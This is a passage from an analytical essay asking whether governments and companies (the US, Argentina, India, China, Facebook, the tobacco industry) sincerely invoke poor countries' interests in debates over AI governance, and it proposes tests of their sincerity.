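- **Financing:** The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank, and several American agencies are starting their own programmes.
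- **AI Agent Standards Initiative:** The government's standards institute will help industry agree on secure ways for AI agents to work together.

Some of this would be useful. A ministry in Lusaka that has bought a system for sorting patients may need a skilled volunteer more than a better model. Including local companies could leave more expertise in the country than a subscription would. Kratsios was also right that no country can realistically build the whole AI stack alone.

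But neither the speech nor the White House's list gives a dollar amount, and some of the financing serves American sellers first. The Export-Import Bank exists to help foreigners buy American goods, and the Small Business Administration lends to American firms. The same administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025.

Kratsios told buyers of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." But the US government still claims authority over where American chips go, and nine months later it tightened the licensing of exports to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries. A buyer who owns the building may therefore still need US permission to replace the chips.

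### What he told the Security Council

Kratsios's position on global governance was the same before and after New Delhi, though his reasons for it changed. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association. He said much the same to the Council on 23 September 2026.

Developing countries falling behind was a main theme in New Delhi, but they are almost absent from the passages of the September 2026 statement that news outlets quoted. The closest is a line in News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), where he said the world could realise the technology's potential only through cooperation built on "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". The Indian Express reported that he also told the Council to share good practice for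 building such capacity, adding, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand."

His main arguments were now self-government and American leadership. He said Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and other countries should regulate for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes his preference for "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear" over a global regulator. It also reports that he wanted "permissionless innovation", which usually means letting companies release products without prior approval. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America leads China "by a lot".

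This pattern suggests that concern for poor countries did not produce the policy. A government that thinks it is winning a race would oppose global limits even if every poor country asked for them. Still, speakers choose reasons to suit their audience, and a development summit is a natural place to discuss development. Kratsios could sincerely believe that global rules would hurt both America and India.

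In September he also cited oversight at home, such as the government's work with frontier companies on testing new models and the clearinghouses through which organisations coordinate the repair of software flaws. In New Delhi he had accepted that people won't trust AI without rules that protect the public. His objection, like the consent objection, is about who writes the rules, but it comes from the opposite side.

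### Argentina argues from liberty

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also wants light rules, but he doesn't cite poverty as the reason. In his September 2026 speech to the General Assembly, he appealed to liberty, growth and Western leadership, according to Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026). He said the West must lead so that AI develops with respect for life, liberty and private property. He presented Argentina as a partner that could offer the United States critical minerals, energy and skilled people.

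Milei responded to fears about jobs by arguing that the world had about 800 million people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so unemployment would now exceed 90% if the number of jobs had never grown. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines must cause permanent mass unemployment, although some workers suffered for decades during earlier changes. It is irrelevant to the risks of engineered pathogens and of AI agents that break into other people's computers.

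The charge of hiding behind the poor does not apply to Milei, because he speaks for his own country and says openly that he wants investment. His policy could still shift costs onto people who never voted for him. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports that he promised "limited liability" to companies that operate with AI agents, and that Argentina is debating a bill that provides for "non-human corporations".

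Under ordinary company law, limited liability means owners can lose only what they invested. Suppose a firm in Buenos Aires with $50,000 in capital runs an agent that takes $20 million from a bank in Barbados. The bank could recover $50,000 at most, unless the law held someone else responsible or made the firm buy insurance. Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados wants developers to pay for such damage, so Argentina and Barbados, both developing countries, are asking for nearly opposite rules.

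### India and the companies at its summit

India's government presented its 2026 AI summit as a chance to give the Global South a voice. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, examined that claim a month beforehand in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that governments and companies both gain from describing the Global South as a single deprived place that needs more AI.

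According to Deshmukh and colleagues, governments advertise their populations to AI companies as a large supply of customers and data. India calls itself the "use case capital" of the world, while Rwanda and Nigeria present themselves as places for these companies to expand. Companies cite the digital divide to argue for more investment. OpenAI's programme in India widens teachers' access to AI, Anthropic promotes its use in farming and education, and Google wants to add AI to public health systems and to test and refine its models there. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that such plans make India a market for existing models and leave control elsewhere.

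Their best evidence is India's public payments system, UPI. The government presents it as an alternative to dependence on large technology companies, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it. A few foreign-owned companies can come to dominate an open system, though UPI has also given hundreds of millions of Indians a free way to pay.

They also describe how companies get heard at the summits, where the second day has each time gone to closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present. Under India's own AI guidelines, regulators should "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". The New Delhi Declaration's praise for voluntary industry measures fits what they expected.

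This is evidence of shared interests and easy access, but it doesn't prove that companies shaped the outcome. The essay doesn't show a company asking India to drop a particular rule. India's government has its own reasons for light regulation, since it wants its software industry to grow and employ people. Deshmukh and colleagues are equally suspicious of the earlier safety summits. They say the voluntary commitments made there can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

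Kratsios's speech a month later supports their point that large companies were selling governments "sovereignty-as-a-service". He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, supplied by American companies.

### China's complaint and China's controls

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their lead. He also said pressing other countries to avoid Chinese technology hurts small nations and splits technical standards.

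Ten days earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for tighter government control of AI at home. According to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*, he wrote that China needed this to protect political stability, defend against cyberattacks and disinformation by "hostile forces", and compete militarily with countries such as the United States.

China already controls AI closely. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The government also blocks most foreign chatbots. In 2020 it restricted exports of some Chinese technology, including algorithms that recommend content to users.

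China is therefore a poor example of a government that cites the needs of the poor to avoid regulation. Its developers face stricter rules at home than American ones do, and Fu told technology companies to obey the law and accept public oversight. The suspicion is that China's complaint about exclusion serves China first, because it is the main target of American chip controls. A campaign for universal access would help Chinese companies sell abroad and buy what they lack. China's domestic rules also do at least as much to protect the government from its citizens as to protect citizens from AI.

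Tiền Phong finds it notable that China warns of AI's dangers while accusing the United States of exaggerating them. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others asked the US government to limit chip sales to China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "threat narratives". The two positions are compatible, since a government can believe AI is dangerous and still doubt that a rival wants to withhold chips for safety reasons.

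### Facebook's campaign for free internet access

Before the present AI boom, Facebook provided a clear case of a company using inclusion in its lobbying. In 2015 it offered Indians a service called Free Basics with the telephone company Reliance Communications. Reliance's customers could open Facebook and a selection of approved websites without paying for data, but they paid the usual price for the rest of the web.

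In December 2015, India's telecommunications regulator asked the public whether telephone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites. A ban would end Facebook's Free Basics service. Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements and prompted its users to send the regulator a prewritten message of support. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the *Times of India* about a farmer in Maharashtra who had used the service to look up weather and crop prices, and asked who could be against it.

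The regulator received about 1.9 million of the ready-made messages. Most praised Free Basics without answering the questions the regulator had asked about pricing, and it complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". It banned such pricing in February 2016, and Facebook withdrew the service from India within days.

Facebook had a point, because about a billion Indians were offline and some free websites are better than none. But the ban threatened its position as gatekeeper more than it threatened poor Indians' access, because telephone companies could still give away limited data for use on any website. Later that year a new competitor, Reliance Jio, offered months of free data, and prices collapsed. The regulator couldn't have counted on that, but it shows that the ban did not keep poor Indians offline.

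Zuckerberg has made a similar argument about the AI models that Meta, formerly Facebook, develops. In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he wrote that open models would give more people around the world access to AI's benefits. He made this argument easier to judge by also explaining why openness was good for Meta, which did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology.

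### Tobacco companies and the "First World" agenda

Critics can rarely prove an industry's motives because the evidence is in private files. In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. The World Health Organization asked a committee of experts led by Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, to study them for evidence of attempts to weaken the organization's work.

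The committee reported in 2000 that companies had tried to persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a "First World" agenda "carried out at the expense of the developing world". The companies worked partly through the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which presented itself as the voice of farmers. In a 1988 memo, an industry consultant explained that companies could control the association's main funding, and that it could "front" for their lobbying on behalf of the third world.

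The argument itself was partly right. Tobacco earned Malawi well over half of its export income. In *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999), the World Bank found that most countries would lose no jobs overall if people smoked less, because smokers would spend the money on other things. It made an exception for a few countries that depended heavily on growing tobacco, most of them in Africa.

The tobacco treaty that governments adopted in 2003 kept controls on tobacco but included a duty to promote other work for growers. African countries, including South Africa, were among those that pushed hardest for strong terms, which undermines the claim that the treaty was a rich-country project. Malawi joined only in 2023.

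The parallel with tobacco has limits. Cigarettes kill many of their users and have few benefits, whereas AI can diagnose illness and teach children. Nobody has published comparable internal files from an AI company about appeals to poor countries. But the tobacco industry ran this kind of campaign in secret, which is a reason to ask AI companies who pays for groups that claim to speak for the Global South.

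### Three tests of sincerity

Outsiders who can't see private files have to judge a speaker's sincerity by its conduct. They can ask whether it would accept rules made where poor countries have an equal vote, which would show whether it is willing to be bound by the countries it speaks for. They can also ask whether it pays for what it promises, and whether it protects its own people from the harms AI does now. A government that neglects its own poor is less believable when it expresses concern for the poor in other countries.

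| Speaker | Accepts an equal vote | Pays for its promises | Protects people from present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No. It rejects global governance and voted against the UN panel's membership. | Unclear. It has named programmes but no sums. | Partly. It wants a law to protect children and workers, but Trump ordered legal challenges to states' AI laws. |
| Argentina | Probably not. Milei rejects "subordination" to international bodies. | It has promised other countries nothing. | Weakly. It has an older data protection law but promises not to regulate AI in advance. |
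| India | Partly. It backs UN reform but insists on national control. | Mostly at home, with about $1.2 billion for its national AI programme. | Partly. Its 2023 data protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies. |
| China | In forums that can't bind it. | Partly, through training and a weather-warning system. | Yes in some areas, with controls that also serve censorship. |
| Facebook, 2015–16 | It obeyed India's regulator after losing. | No. Telephone companies bore the cost of the free data. | Poorly in Myanmar, where it had two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. |

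None of the five fully passes. The United States does worst on the vote, and its rejection is so broad that changing the procedure seems unlikely to alter it. Milei said Argentina would stay in multilateral bodies, according to Aries Online's *Milei en la ONU*, but he has taken it out of the World Health Organization. He never claimed to speak for other countries, so failing the first test doesn't make him insincere.

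India's foreign minister told the General Assembly that AI would be part of India's "partnership agenda with the global South", and Jahangir and Hendrix list India among the signatories of a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform. But Deshmukh and colleagues say that automated welfare decisions have excluded people from benefits, with little accountability. A government that wants to export its digital systems as a model for poor countries should be able to show that they work for poor people at home.

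The tests can mislead. A government may care about people in Malawi and still refuse an equal vote because it thinks only its own citizens should be able to bind it. A poor government may fail to pay because it has no money. The tests also don't measure whether a policy is wise, since a speaker could pass all three and be wrong about what AI will do.

### Why a bad motive doesn't refute an argument

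Evidence that Kratsios wants to sell chips is a reason to check his claims, but not a reason to think them false. Rejecting a claim because of who gains from it is a fallacy, and the same reasoning would have led critics of the tobacco companies to ignore Malawi's farmers.

Motive matters more when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Anyone can look up whether AI use in Africa lags behind Europe, so Kratsios's interest in saying so makes no difference. His claim that a focus on safety causes the gap can also be checked, and the evidence on electricity, skills and money counts against it. But a promise that a customer will keep control of an American-built data centre is about future conduct. A minister weighing that promise should ask what the US government would gain by breaking it, and get the terms in writing.

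If a developer says that independent testing would delay a medical product by a year, outsiders may be unable to check the claim because only the company holds the relevant information. The company's interest in avoiding the test is then a good reason to ask for its records.

### Safety language can be self-serving too

Supporters of AI safety governance also have interests. Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, so a licensing requirement can protect large companies from competition. Kratsios's remark about entrenched incumbents is a fair warning about badly designed rules, although he proposes buying from those same incumbents.

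In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to make its AI Act less demanding, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI said that European officials had asked for its views. Its position may have been consistent, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But the licensing rules he asked for were only a proposal, and the company had resisted stricter terms in a bill that was about to become law.

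Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council that no single actor should dominate AI, A News reported. That is easy to say, so the tests for development arguments should apply here too. Amodei's plan for pacing starts with companies in democratic countries, gives poor countries no vote or compensation, and would keep advanced chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He has reasons for each condition, and some may be good, but poor countries' governments have as much cause to examine them as to examine Kratsios's offer.

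Governments also use safety and security language for national advantage. American officials have treated computing power as both a danger and a commercial asset, and Chen's article puts protection against cyberattacks alongside protection of the Communist Party's rule. The language is useful because the danger in each case is partly real.

Some rules give less cause for suspicion because they burden the people who propose them. A frontier developer that asks for licensing could offer to obey the conditions before its competitors have to. A government that asks poor countries to accept a slowdown could pay into a fund first. A government that says safety rules keep AI from the poor could drop its own licence requirements for buyers in Indonesia and Brazil.
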